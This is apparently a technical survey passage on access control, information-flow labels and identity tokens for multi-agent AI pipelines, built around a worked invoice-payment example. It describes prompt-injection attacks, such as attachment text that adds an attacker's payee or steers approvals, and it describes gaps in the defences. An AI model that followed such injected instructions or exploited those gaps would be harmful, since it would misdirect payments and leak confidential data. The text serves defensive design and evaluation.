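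Progent limits the damage by comparing the two versions. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Anything else is an expansion, including a change that swaps one permission for another. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison, so a persuasive text cannot influence it. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, while an expansion needs approval.

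Suppose MATCH finds that the purchase order for invoice 44 is for 4,800 euros. Reducing PAY's limit from 5,000 to 4,800 narrows the policy and takes effect at once. Adding the attacker's account as a payee expands it, so Progent would hold the change for approval. An attacker could still do harm by narrowing the policy, for example by getting the model to remove the permission to pay supplier 9, which would stop the job. If the first policy allowed transfers to any account, restricting them to the attacker's account would also count as narrowing.

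With revisions, successful attacks fell to 1.0% on AgentDojo. But Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion in that test, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing. The low rate shows mainly that the model wrote good policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. That result depends on the reviewer knowing what to look for, but Yan's participants often approved actions that nobody had requested. Only 6% of Progent's revisions were expansions, though, so a reviewer would have few decisions to make.

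Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a team of seven agents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. They used one policy for the whole team, though Progent also allows a separate policy for each agent. The result therefore doesn't show what separate policies for each stage would add.

### When a model also applies the rules

Some company rules concern the order of steps and depend on what a customer said, so they are hard to write as conditions on a tool call. The system in *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) handles such rules for customer-service agents. Before the agent is deployed, a model converts the company's written policy into a chart of steps. During a conversation, a second model, the verifier, tracks which steps are complete and sends the agent instructions for the next one.

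A gate covers the tools that change data, such as one that cancels a booking. If the agent calls one of these tools before completing the required steps, PolicyGuide removes the call and the verifier explains what is missing. The gate then switches off until the customer's next message, so if the agent immediately repeats the call without completing the steps, the gate won't block it. If the verifier fails with an error, the conversation continues without it.

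PolicyGuide made agents more reliable, raising their average chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task from 42% to 62% across airline, retail and telecom tasks. Putting the same chart in the agent's prompt, without the verifier or the gate, did not improve its record on permitted changes in any of the three areas. When simulated customers lied about what they were entitled to, their attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with PolicyGuide and 20% without it.

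A gate that lets an action through on the second try would be useless for PAY, because even one wrong transfer does harm. Kang and colleagues describe PolicyGuide as advisory and suggest stricter gates for systems that need them. A verifier of this kind could help APPROVE follow the company's procedure, while ordinary code controls the bank connection.

### The same request under four sets of permissions

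Most tests of these systems rerun the whole agent for each defence. A model's output varies between runs, so one defence may be tested on a request to delete a file and another on a harmless request to read it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) avoids this by saving one request and replaying it under different permissions.

The experiment used 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and five small models that ran locally. In each run, the model received a task and fetched some content with an attacker's instruction in it. Hagverdiyev saved the model's next request, reset the simulated service to the same state each time, and submitted the request with four kinds of authorization:

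- a broad credential, which is valid for the task but allows any action on any resource
- a scoped credential, which lists the permitted actions and resources
- a scoped credential that also requires proof of who is sending it
- a scoped credential whose rules Open Policy Agent checks separately

Each model went through every scenario ten times. An execution counted as harmful if the service carried out a request outside the task's authority.

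| Model | Requests outside the task's authority | Harmful executions, broad credential | Harmful executions, each scoped condition | Safe next step after a refusal (basic scoped credential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 of 1,280 (35.5%) | 0 | 595 of 636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 of 1,280 (37.8%) | 0 | 484 of 522 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 of 1,267 (36.7%) | 0 | 491 of 629 |
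| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 of 1,277 (10.4%) | 0 | 83 of 154 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 of 1,270 (8.9%) | 0 | 113 of 113 |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their authority. With the broad credential, the service executed 1,649 of them, and the rest failed for other reasons. The scoped conditions blocked all 2,054 and refused no permitted requests.

The scoped credentials enforce the same list of permitted actions that defines harm, so any result other than zero would have meant a bug. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced boundary should produce zero. The figures for the broad credential are more informative because they measure how often a misled model would have done damage. They apply to small models and simple attacks, and a stronger model might resist more often.

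After a refusal, each model got one more turn. Between 54% and 100% of these turns were safe, meaning the model either made a permitted request that worked or stopped calling tools. None led to a harmful execution. But a model that gives up also counts as safe, and Hagverdiyev did not check whether the final answers were correct, so the experiment can't show how much useful work the models still do after a refusal.

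The checks added little delay. A request took about 2 milliseconds with either the broad credential or the basic scoped one, and a median of 14 to 24 milliseconds with Open Policy Agent, depending on the model. These times cover whole requests on one computer, and refused requests end early, so they don't isolate the time spent on the check.

Hagverdiyev also tried six AgentDojo tasks with Llama 3.2 3B. With the injected instructions, the benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with scoped ones. This is consistent with the main experiment, but the evidence is weak. The model completed the user's task in only 5 of the runs with broad permissions and 6 of those with scoped ones, and in many runs it never reached the injected text.

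In both tests, a person wrote the list of permitted actions for every task. The results show that a scoped credential works when its scope is right, but the tests did not measure how often a developer or a model would get the scope right.

### What a correct policy still allows

Suppose supplier 9 never delivered the goods on invoice 44. The payee is correct, the amount is within the limit and PAY has made no other transfer, so the enforcement point lets the payment through. MATCH doesn't catch the fraud either, because a purchase order shows only that the company ordered the goods. The company could also require a delivery record, but then somebody would have to check that the record is true.

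Repeated payments can also get past a correct policy. In an early trial, Hagverdiyev saw a legitimate payment go through twice because the scoped credential listed what the agent could do but not how often. PAY's limit of one transfer prevents this within a job. But if two clerks start the pipeline for invoice 44, each job has its own limit and the company pays twice. The enforcement point therefore needs to count transfers for each invoice number across all jobs. A supplier who sends many small false invoices would still stay below every limit unless the company also caps its monthly payments to each supplier.

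Some attacks do harm by leading a model to choose badly among permitted options. Shi and colleagues excluded two such AgentDojo attacks, in which hidden text causes an agent to book a different but genuine hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that need no extra permission. APPROVE has the same weakness. Its policy must let it record either an approval or a rejection, so if a line in the attachment gets its model to approve a bad invoice, the enforcement point has no rule to block the approval.

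## How rules and data labels combine from stage to stage

Even if a company writes a sensible policy for every stage, the stages together can produce a bad result. For example, confidential prices from MATCH can end up in PAY's notice to supplier 9. To prevent this, the company needs rules for how authority passes from one party to another and rules that stay with data after a stage has read it.

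### Delegation and sequence

When the clerk starts the pipeline, the company gives the whole job a limited set of permissions, called the root grant, and no stage may do anything outside it. For invoice 44, the root grant might cover reading one email and its attachment, querying purchase orders, recording one decision, transferring at most 5,000 euros to supplier 9's account on file, and sending one notice.

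In delegation, one party gives another some of its authority. If PAY uses a helper agent to send the notice, PAY is the parent and the helper is the child. The child's permissions must be a subset of the parent's. Attenuation means passing on authority in a form that the recipient can narrow but not widen, for example in a signed token.

A sequence works differently. PAY runs after MATCH, but its authority does not come from MATCH, which has no access to the bank. If each stage's permissions had to be a subset of those of the stage before, no stage after READ could do anything except read the email. The correct condition compares each stage with the root grant G:

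P(READ) ⊆ G, P(MATCH) ⊆ G, P(APPROVE) ⊆ G, P(PAY) ⊆ G.

Data moves along a line from READ to PAY, while authority branches out from the root grant to each stage separately.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) gives an exact test for delegation. The child's purpose can be no broader than the parent's, and its data labels, operations and destinations must each be a subset of the parent's. Each grant also has a depth that falls with every delegation, and a grant at depth zero cannot be delegated further. For example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may create a helper to format the summary and return it to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address to the helper's destinations, the system refuses before the helper starts. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding software computes the narrower scope, so a misled agent cannot write a wider one. *The Agent Operating System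 (AOS)* (2026) requires a child that needs more than its parent has to get a new grant from an independent authority.

The subset test is not enough for permissions that get used up. Suppose PAY may make one transfer and delegates this to two helpers. Each helper's permission is a subset of PAY's, and the company pays twice. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose a shared ledger that reserves part of the job's budget B before each action, checking and reserving in one indivisible step. The ledger allows a reservation only if

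reserved + spent ≤ B

still holds afterwards, so the number of helpers makes no difference. But n jobs with fresh grants can still spend nB, so the principal also needs a limit across jobs, as with duplicate payments of one invoice.

### Intersecting policies

Several sets of rules usually apply to one action. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, combine them by intersection. They write a policy as P = (A, D, C), where A lists the allowed resources, D the denied resources and C the constraints, such as a spending limit. The intersection of two policies is

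P₁ ∩ P₂ = (A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∪ D₂, MostRestrictive(C₁, C₂)).

A resource is available only if both policies allow it, and a denial in either one is enough to block it. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, a companion paper, define MostRestrictive as the lowest of any numeric limits, the intersection of allowed patterns, and the union of denied patterns and required proofs. For PAY's transfer, the combination might look like this:

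| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root grant | Supplier 9's account on file | None | At most 5,000 euros |
| Bank tool | Any supplier's account on file | Accounts added today | At most 20,000 euros |
| Company | Any account | Suppliers under investigation | Requires proof of approval |
| Intersection | Supplier 9's account on file | Accounts added today, suppliers under investigation | At most 5,000 euros, requires proof of approval |

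To prove that permissions cannot grow, let π(P) be the set of all pairs (r, op) of a resource and an operation that P permits. A pair belongs to π(P) if r matches A, r does not match D, and op satisfies C. Now take any pair in π(P ∩ Q):

1. The resource r matches the allowed list of both policies, so it matches P's.
2. It matches nothing in the combined denied list, so it matches nothing in P's.
3. The operation satisfies the tighter constraints, so it satisfies P's.

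The pair therefore belongs to π(P), which means that π(P ∩ Q) ⊆ π(P). In a chain of delegations, each child's policy is the parent's policy intersected with something else. Repeating the argument gives

π(Pₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ π(P₁) ⊆ π(P₀).

Deny lists only get longer along the chain, so anything the first policy denies stays denied. For a sequence of stages, the calculation has to start again from the root grant at each stage, because intersecting PAY's policy with MATCH's would leave PAY unable to pay anyone.

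The proof is short because it assumes the hard parts, namely that every request goes through an enforcement point that applies the combined policy and that attackers cannot forge signatures or alter the registry of agents. Wei and Xiong prove a similar result for a broader model and add the condition that a tool's declared effects must include everything it does. A mail tool that secretly forwards a copy would violate this condition.

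The result of MostRestrictive also has to be at least as strict as both of its inputs. Taking the lowest number works for a maximum, such as 5,000 euros, but for a rule that at least two people must approve, the higher number is stricter. Patterns also have to match the names they are meant to block. In one of Rajagopalan and Rao's examples, a rule that denies "\*credential\*" is supposed to block a file called "cred.txt", but with ordinary wildcards it does not.

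In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, a missing policy adds no constraints. If the company's policy failed to load, PAY would no longer require evidence of approval, and their proof would still hold for the remaining policies. Refusing the request when a policy is missing would be safer. They acknowledge that intersecting policies cannot correct a badly written one or prevent a stage from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

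### Labels that follow the data

Intersection limits what a stage can do, but it does not track what the stage has read. To track that, each piece of data needs a label that records how sensitive it is and how far its source can be trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks both.

The sensitivity label on a piece of data can be a list of the people who may read it, and the trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". When the system combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either input was. For example, the attachment to invoice 44 is untrusted, and the accounts department, the purchasing department and supplier 9 may all read it. The purchase order is trusted, and only the two departments may read it. A note based on both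 documents is untrusted, and supplier 9 may not read it.

In the basic version of this tracking, labels spread through an agent's run as follows:

1. A tool returns data with a label attached.
2. The conversation history takes on the combined label of every message in it.
3. The model's output gets the label of everything in its prompt, since nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used.
4. Before a tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy.
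5. The tool's result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 4. An action with consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence it, and a message may go out only if every recipient may read its contents. The second policy alone would keep confidential prices out of the message to supplier 9, but it would not stop an injected instruction from triggering a payment.

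With these rules, a single untrusted email can prevent an agent from doing anything important for the rest of its run. FIDES partly avoids this by adapting the dual LLM pattern. It hides a tool's result from the main model only when the result would make the conversation's label stricter. Its labels also record the form of the quarantined model's answer, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject free text from the same source.

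On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded. Costa and colleagues excluded cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. In banking, FIDES with checks completed far fewer ordinary tasks than the basic agent without checks (52.5% compared with 98.8%). Many of the banking tasks require an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. These figures are for GPT-4o, an older model, and FIDES did better with the reasoning model o1.

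### The Most Restrictive Set

FIDES checks labels while the agent runs. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the session starts. Its Most Restrictive Set algorithm either combines the policies of all the tools an agent has asked for into one policy for the session or rejects the whole set.

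Each tool i has a classification Cᵢ, which is Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted, in rising order. It also has a flag φᵢ, equal to 1 if its data must not leave the organisation, and a set Zᵢ of network zones where it may run. The policy also states whether the tool is outbound, meaning that it can send data outside. The algorithm combines the values like this:

- classification: C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ), where C₀ is the classification of the data at the start
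- ban on transmission: φ = max(φ₁, …, φₙ)
- network zones: Z = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ

If one tool has a ban, the ban therefore applies to the whole session, and no later tool can lift it. The algorithm rejects any set that contains an outbound tool if there is a ban or if C is Confidential or higher. It also rejects any set whose tools have no zone in common. A further check compares the combined data flow with security controls that individual tools set to "deny". Adding a tool can never loosen these restrictions, because it cannot lower a maximum or enlarge an intersection.

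The algorithm has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have a classification at least as high as C, so a Public tool cannot join a session that handles Confidential data. Taint mode drops this requirement but keeps the other checks. A Public tool may then process Confidential data as long as the output stays Confidential.

The algorithm has to examine all the tools together because checking them in pairs can miss a zone conflict. Suppose READ's tools may run in the mail or office zone, MATCH's in the office or database zone, and PAY's in the database or mail zone. READ and MATCH share the office zone, MATCH and PAY share the database zone, and READ and PAY share the mail zone. But no zone is common to all three, so a program that checked only pairs would approve a session that can't run in any zone.

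Schneider and colleagues ran the algorithm on every pair and triple of 16 policies, which cover 32 tools:

| Combination | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

Every triple that the algorithm blocked contained a pair it would have blocked anyway, so the higher rates for triples do not come from three-way conflicts like the one with the zones. In taint mode, 12 of the policies are all compatible with one another, and so are three others. That makes 220 + 1 = 221 triples without a conflicting pair, exactly the number the algorithm allowed. The counts also match in clearance mode.

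These are shares of possible combinations, and they depend on how the researchers classified the tools, so they do not show how many real jobs would fail. But some conflicts would clearly be a problem. In either mode, a coding agent could not read a local file and search the web in the same session, because the file reader is Confidential and web search is outbound. The email policy conflicts with all 15 others. Schneider and colleagues argue that a company can correct a mistaken block but cannot undo a leak. This is a good argument for a payment system, but people would probably stop using a general assistant that blocked so much of their work.

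The algorithm also doesn't label how trustworthy a source is. It can keep confidential prices from supplier 9, but it would not detect that an account number came from the supplier's attachment. The invoice pipeline would also need a trust label like the one in FIDES.

### MATCH and PAY in one session or two

Suppose MATCH's database tool is Confidential and internal, while PAY's tools are Public and outbound. If both stages run in one session, the combined classification is

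C = max(Public, Confidential, Public) = Confidential.

Both modes reject the session, so the company cannot pay the invoice. Clearance mode rejects it because PAY's tools are only Public. Taint mode skips that check but rejects it because confidential data would share a session with an outbound tool.

In a footnote, Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long chains into shorter ones and checking each separately. If MATCH and PAY run in separate sessions, both pass, because MATCH's session has no outbound tool and PAY's has only Public tools. But the starting classification C₀ is optional and defaults to Public. If MATCH's output includes a remark that quotes supplier 8's prices, and the orchestrator passes it to PAY as ordinary text, the second session treats the remark as Public. PAY can then email it to supplier 9, even though both sessions passed the check.

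The orchestrator can close this gap by starting each session with the strictest label of the data it receives. PAY's session then starts with C₀ = Confidential, and the algorithm rejects it. Wei and Xiong similarly recommend assuming that data that arrives without a label has the strictest label it could have picked up.

### Keeping labels after a session ends

Labels are easy to lose when an agent saves something for later. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes how a model can summarise an untrusted web page and save the summary as its own note. In a later session, the note is genuinely the agent's, but nothing shows where its content came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with a new tracking system, NeuroTaint, on 30 cases in which data moved between sessions or agents. FIDES detected 5 and NeuroTaint detected 28.

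*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example similar to invoice 44. On Monday, a user asks an agent to retrieve an invoice and save its details, which include an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The SPA system stores each result with its label and shows the planning model only a description of the result. When the plan runs, the system retrieves the stored value with its original label.

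In a version of AgentDojo with tasks spread over several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against SPA. But enforcing the labels reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate tasks use outside data to decide on an action.

Labels can also let an agent ask for approval less often. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command line for agents that stores labels with files, so the labels persist into later sessions. It asks for approval only when a command's effects would break a rule. On office-style tasks, this reduced approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 compared with a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not guarantee was safe. Task completion fell by 7.9 percentage points.

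### Releasing only what the supplier may see

If labels can only become stricter, more and more data ends up with the strictest one. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls ended up running under a sensitive label. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, as did letting agents communicate directly. With four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of calls under a sensitive label by about five percentage points compared with direct links. But labels spread even with ideal links, so the researchers conclude that a system also needs a way to relax labels.

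Relaxing a label for a stated reason is called release, or declassification. For invoice 44, the orchestrator can build a new record with four fields: the invoice number, amount, payment date and supplier number. It labels this record Public and passes nothing else from MATCH's session to PAY. The second session now starts at Public and passes the check, so PAY can make the transfer and send its standard notice. The remark about supplier 8 remains in MATCH's session with its Confidential label.

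The source of each value matters as much as the list of fields. If MATCH's model fills in the amount, a hidden instruction could get it to enter one of supplier 8's prices, which would look like a valid amount. Copying the invoice number, amount and supplier number from the clerk's original request avoids this. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar rule for values that a model has to suggest. Trusted code converts the suggestion to a standard form, checks it against trusted records, and releases it for one destination field only.

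"Public" is also a crude label for this record, since the company wants supplier 9, but not everyone else, to see it. PAY's policy limits who can receive the record, but a release can include that limit too. In *MNC* (2026), each release specifies its purpose, recipient and fields, whether the recipient may forward the data, and how long the release lasts. *Agent libOS* (2026) makes each release valid only once, for one sender, one destination and one exact message, though it cannot control what the recipient does afterwards.

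Even with this narrow release, the payment itself reveals that MATCH found a suitable purchase order and APPROVE accepted the invoice. FIDES would not block this kind of inference because it tracks only the data passed to a tool. Here the company can accept the leak, since it cannot pay the supplier without revealing that it approved the invoice.

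## How each stage records who invoked it

PAY's policy works only if the enforcement point can distinguish PAY's requests from READ's. Anyone who investigates the payment later also needs to know who called PAY and on whose behalf. A complete record of the stage contains four identities, which many logs combine in a single "user" field.

| Identity | Meaning | For the payment of invoice 44 |
|---|---|---|
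| Principal | The person or organisation on whose authority the pipeline runs | The company |
| Invoking entity | The person, service or agent that directly called the stage | The orchestrator |
| Software identity | The program that ran the stage | PAY, version 2.4.1 |
| Model version | The model that produced the stage's requests | The exact release PAY used that day |

Leaving out any of these can stop an investigation. If the accounts office also pays bills for a subsidiary, a record without the principal doesn't show whose bill the transfer paid. Without the invoking entity, a call that a hijacked READ made directly to PAY looks like one from the orchestrator. Without the software identity, the record has the same flaw as the shared account. The model version matters most when a fault affects many jobs. If APPROVE starts accepting bad invoices after a model update, the company can use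 the version to find the other decisions to recheck.

The clerk invokes the orchestrator, so an investigator who follows the calls back from PAY should reach the clerk in two steps.

### Delegation and impersonation

A stage can act for somebody else in two ways, which the standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020) calls impersonation and delegation. If PAY impersonates the clerk, the payment service receives a credential that names only the clerk, so it can't tell PAY from the clerk. With delegation, the credential names both.

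A credential used for impersonation can be limited to one minute or a single use. But the payment service's log will still record the clerk as the sender, even if a model sent the money while the clerk was away. Baron's survey suggests that this gap in the logs is fairly common.

### Proving which program is running

Before anyone can delegate to PAY, PAY has to prove that it is PAY. It could use a password, but the password would have to be stored somewhere, and another stage might read it. SPIFFE, a set of open standards for identifying running software, avoids this. In SPIRE, a widely used implementation, the process is roughly as follows:

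1. The company registers a name, such as spiffe://company.example/pay, with a description of the program that may use it. The description might give its system account and the software image it runs from.
2. When PAY starts, it asks a helper program on the same machine for its identity.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and compares the answer with the registered description.
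4. If they match, PAY receives a private key and a short-lived certificate for its name. The helper renews the certificate before it expires.

This only separates the stages if they run as separate processes. If all four run in one process, they get the same certificate. The name also identifies the program, not the model, so it could stay the same when a developer switches PAY to a different model.

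### Exchanging one token for another

The certificate doesn't show whom PAY is acting for. OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password, handles this with access tokens. Many are JSON Web Tokens, which are short lists of named fields, or claims, with a digital signature over them. In token exchange, a program trades one token for another:

1. PAY sends an authorization server two tokens, a subject token that represents the company and an actor token that represents PAY. It also names the service where it will use the result.
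2. The server validates both tokens and decides whether PAY may act for the company. The subject token can name a permitted actor in a claim called "may_act".
3. The server issues a new token for that service, with the company in the "sub" (subject) claim and PAY in the "act" (actor) claim.

If PAY sends only the subject token, the exchange can produce impersonation but not delegation.

To record a series of calls, the server puts one "act" claim inside another. The current actor is on the outside:

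```json
{
  "sub": "company-accounts",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "pay",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

READ, MATCH and APPROVE are absent from the chain because they neither called PAY nor gave it authority. The chain follows calls, not data, so you need data labels to show that an account number came from READ.

The standard also lets a service base access decisions only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". A payment service that follows this rule can't refuse a transfer on the grounds that the wrong program called PAY, so PAY has to check its caller itself.

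### Carrying the job's details unchanged

An exchanged token shows who is acting but may contain nothing about the job. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a token that includes both. It works within one trust domain, a group of systems under the same security controls:

1. The clerk's request reaches the orchestrator with an ordinary access token.
2. The orchestrator sends that token and the job's details to the domain's transaction token service.
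3. The service decides which details to include and signs a new token that lasts minutes or less.
4. The programs that work on the job pass this token along. Each one checks the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time before acting.

For invoice 44, the service signs the supplier number and amount into a token before READ opens the attachment. A hijacked READ can still put false values in its output, but it can't change the token without invalidating the signature. Code in PAY can then compare READ's output with the signed values.

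The short lifetime causes a problem for slow jobs. If APPROVE waits overnight for a budget holder, the token expires, and the service is not allowed to replace it. The orchestrator has to request a new token with a new transaction number, so the company also needs a job number to link the two transaction numbers.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that these tokens do not resist replay, in which a thief reuses a copied token. A service can refuse a transaction number it has already seen, but this may not be feasible when several copies of the service run without shared memory. Because a copied token can be reused, the draft forbids writing complete tokens to logs. It also forbids a program from using a transaction token to prove its own identity, so PAY still needs its certificate.

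### A token for PAY

The basic transaction token names the program that requested it but has no standard place for details about agents. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds a claim called "agentic_ctx" for this. With invented values, PAY's decoded token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "aud": "company.example",
  "txn": "7f3a-91c2",
  "sub": "company-accounts",
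  "scope": "invoice.pay",
  "req_wl": "orchestrator.company.example,pay.company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/orchestrator" },
  "rctx": { "started_by": "clerk-17" },
  "tctx": {
    "job": "2026-1205-03",
    "invoice": "44",
    "supplier": "9",
    "amount": "5000.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "current_actor": "spiffe://company.example/pay",
    "originator": "spiffe://company.example/orchestrator",
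    "chain_metadata": { "hop_count": 2 },
    "prov": {
      "version": "2.4.1",
      "model_id": "example-model-2026-11"
    }
  }
}
```

The token is valid for five minutes, from "iat" to "exp". The principal is in "sub", though a company whose staff log in individually might put the clerk there instead. The list in "req_wl" shows that the orchestrator requested the first token and PAY requested its replacement. PAY's software identity is in "current_actor", and the model version is in "model_id". The job's details are in "tctx", and the purpose is in "scope".

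PAY gets this version by sending the orchestrator's token back to the token service before it calls the payment service. The token service updates the current actor, adds one to the hop count and may narrow the scope. It must not change the principal, the transaction number or the originator. The hop count is 2 because the orchestrator calls each stage directly. If PAY then used a helper agent to send the notice, the helper's token would have a hop count of 3, and its "agentic_ctx" would list only the orchestrator and the helper. PAY would appear only in "req_wl".

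The two drafts differ on two points. Raut separates the names in "req_wl" with commas and attributes this format to the base draft, but the base draft's latest version leaves the format open. The base draft also warns that replacing tokens can defeat their main purpose, while Raut's design depends on a replacement at every agent. If an agent skips the replacement, the token still names the previous agent and the hop count is too low.

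The model version is the least certain of the four identities. It appears in Raut's draft only as an example of an optional field. The token service must not accept an unverified value from an agent for any field that affects authorization, so the model version should come from a company-maintained register. But the register shows only which model the company assigned to PAY. If another company hosts the model, PAY's code should also record the version that the provider reports with each reply.

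### Two meanings of "actor"

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules for naming actors in several kinds of token, including transaction tokens. Each actor has a name and an issuer that shows which naming scheme the name belongs to, since two organisations could both have a service called "pay". A recommended third field classifies the actor, for example as an AI agent.

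Under this profile, each new actor goes in the outermost "act" claim, as in token exchange, so "act" in PAY's token would name PAY. In Raut, "act" never changes after the first token, so it names the orchestrator. A service that applied one draft's rules to the other's tokens would record the wrong actor.

McGuinness also recommends that services authorise the principal and current actor as a pair. Otherwise, any program with a token that names the company can use the company's rights, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem again. With the pair check, the payment service would refuse a token that names the company as principal and READ as actor, even though the company is allowed to make payments.

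### Receipts for earlier actors

A recipient who reads a nested chain relies on the latest issuer to have copied the earlier actors faithfully, because only that issuer's signature covers the whole token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, adds separate evidence for each one. An issuer that adds an actor also signs a receipt with the principal, the actor and the time. If rₖ is the kth receipt, it also contains

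hₖ = SHA-256(rₖ₋₁),

a fingerprint of the receipt before it. The first receipt has no fingerprint. A recipient can check each signature with the public key of the issuer that made it, then check that the fingerprints match. A later issuer can't invent an earlier receipt without the earlier issuer's private key.

Receipts are most useful when several organisations issue tokens. For invoice 44, a single token service inside the company issues them all, and McGuinness warns that receipts add little in that case. Receipts also don't protect against a compromised issuer of the current token. Because issuers sign the receipts, a receipt doesn't prove that PAY itself took part. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses this by having each actor sign for its own step.

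A competing proposal, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026), defines six ways to preserve an actor chain. They differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether recipients can verify it.

These 2026 documents are all Internet-Drafts, working papers of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. A draft expires within six months unless a newer version replaces it. The table gives the newest versions as of early December 2026.

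| Draft | Newest version | Expiry date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | 11, July 2026 | 31 January 2027 | Working group reached consensus, write-up pending in August |
| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | 02, May 2026 | 23 November 2026 | Individual draft, past its expiry date |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | 00, April 2026 | 1 November 2026 | Individual draft, past its expiry date |
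| Actor receipts (McGuinness) | 00, July 2026 | 5 January 2027 | Individual draft |
| Actor-signed proofs (McGuinness) | 00, July 2026 | 5 January 2027 | Individual draft |
| Actor chains (Krishnan and colleagues) | 01, June 2026 | 17 December 2026 | Individual draft |

A company could reasonably plan around transaction tokens, but the agent extensions may change a great deal or disappear.

### Narrowing a credential without asking the issuer

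With token exchange, PAY has to contact a server to get a narrower token for its helper. A macaroon, a kind of credential that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets the holder narrow it alone. The issuer has a secret key K and computes a code from the macaroon's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

HMAC is a function whose output nobody can produce without the key. To add a restriction c₁, the holder uses the old code as the key for a new one:

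s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

The holder then passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. For invoice 44, the orchestrator could take a macaroon for paying suppliers, add "supplier 9 only" and "at most 5,000 euros", and give the result to PAY. PAY could add "at most 4,800 euros", but it couldn't remove the earlier limits, because it would need an earlier code and HMAC can't be reversed to recover one. The payment service, which knows K, recomputes the codes and checks every restriction.

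Macaroons work well for attenuation but record identity poorly. The issuer doesn't learn who passed the macaroon to whom, and a restriction doesn't show who added it. Any service that can check a macaroon holds the root key K, so it can also create new ones. Macaroons of this kind therefore work badly between organisations that don't fully trust each other.

### Making a stolen token useless

An ordinary access token or macaroon works for anyone who has a copy. A sender-constrained token works only for a program that also holds a particular private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth standard, does this for access tokens:

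1. PAY creates a private key and a matching public key, and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private one.
2. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. With each request, PAY sends a short signed proof that contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint.

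A thief who copies the token from a log can't sign a new DPoP proof. For transaction tokens, McGuinness suggests a separate proof mechanism designed for workloads. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it shows that PAY contacted the payment service but not that PAY asked for 5,000 euros.

### Where identity records fail

None of these credentials helps if the stages share one identity. If READ and PAY present the same certificate, the token service will issue correctly signed tokens that name the same actor for both. The same problem occurs when one OAuth registration covers a whole platform of agents. McGuinness warns that the registration doesn't identify which agent is acting, so each request needs to name its actor.

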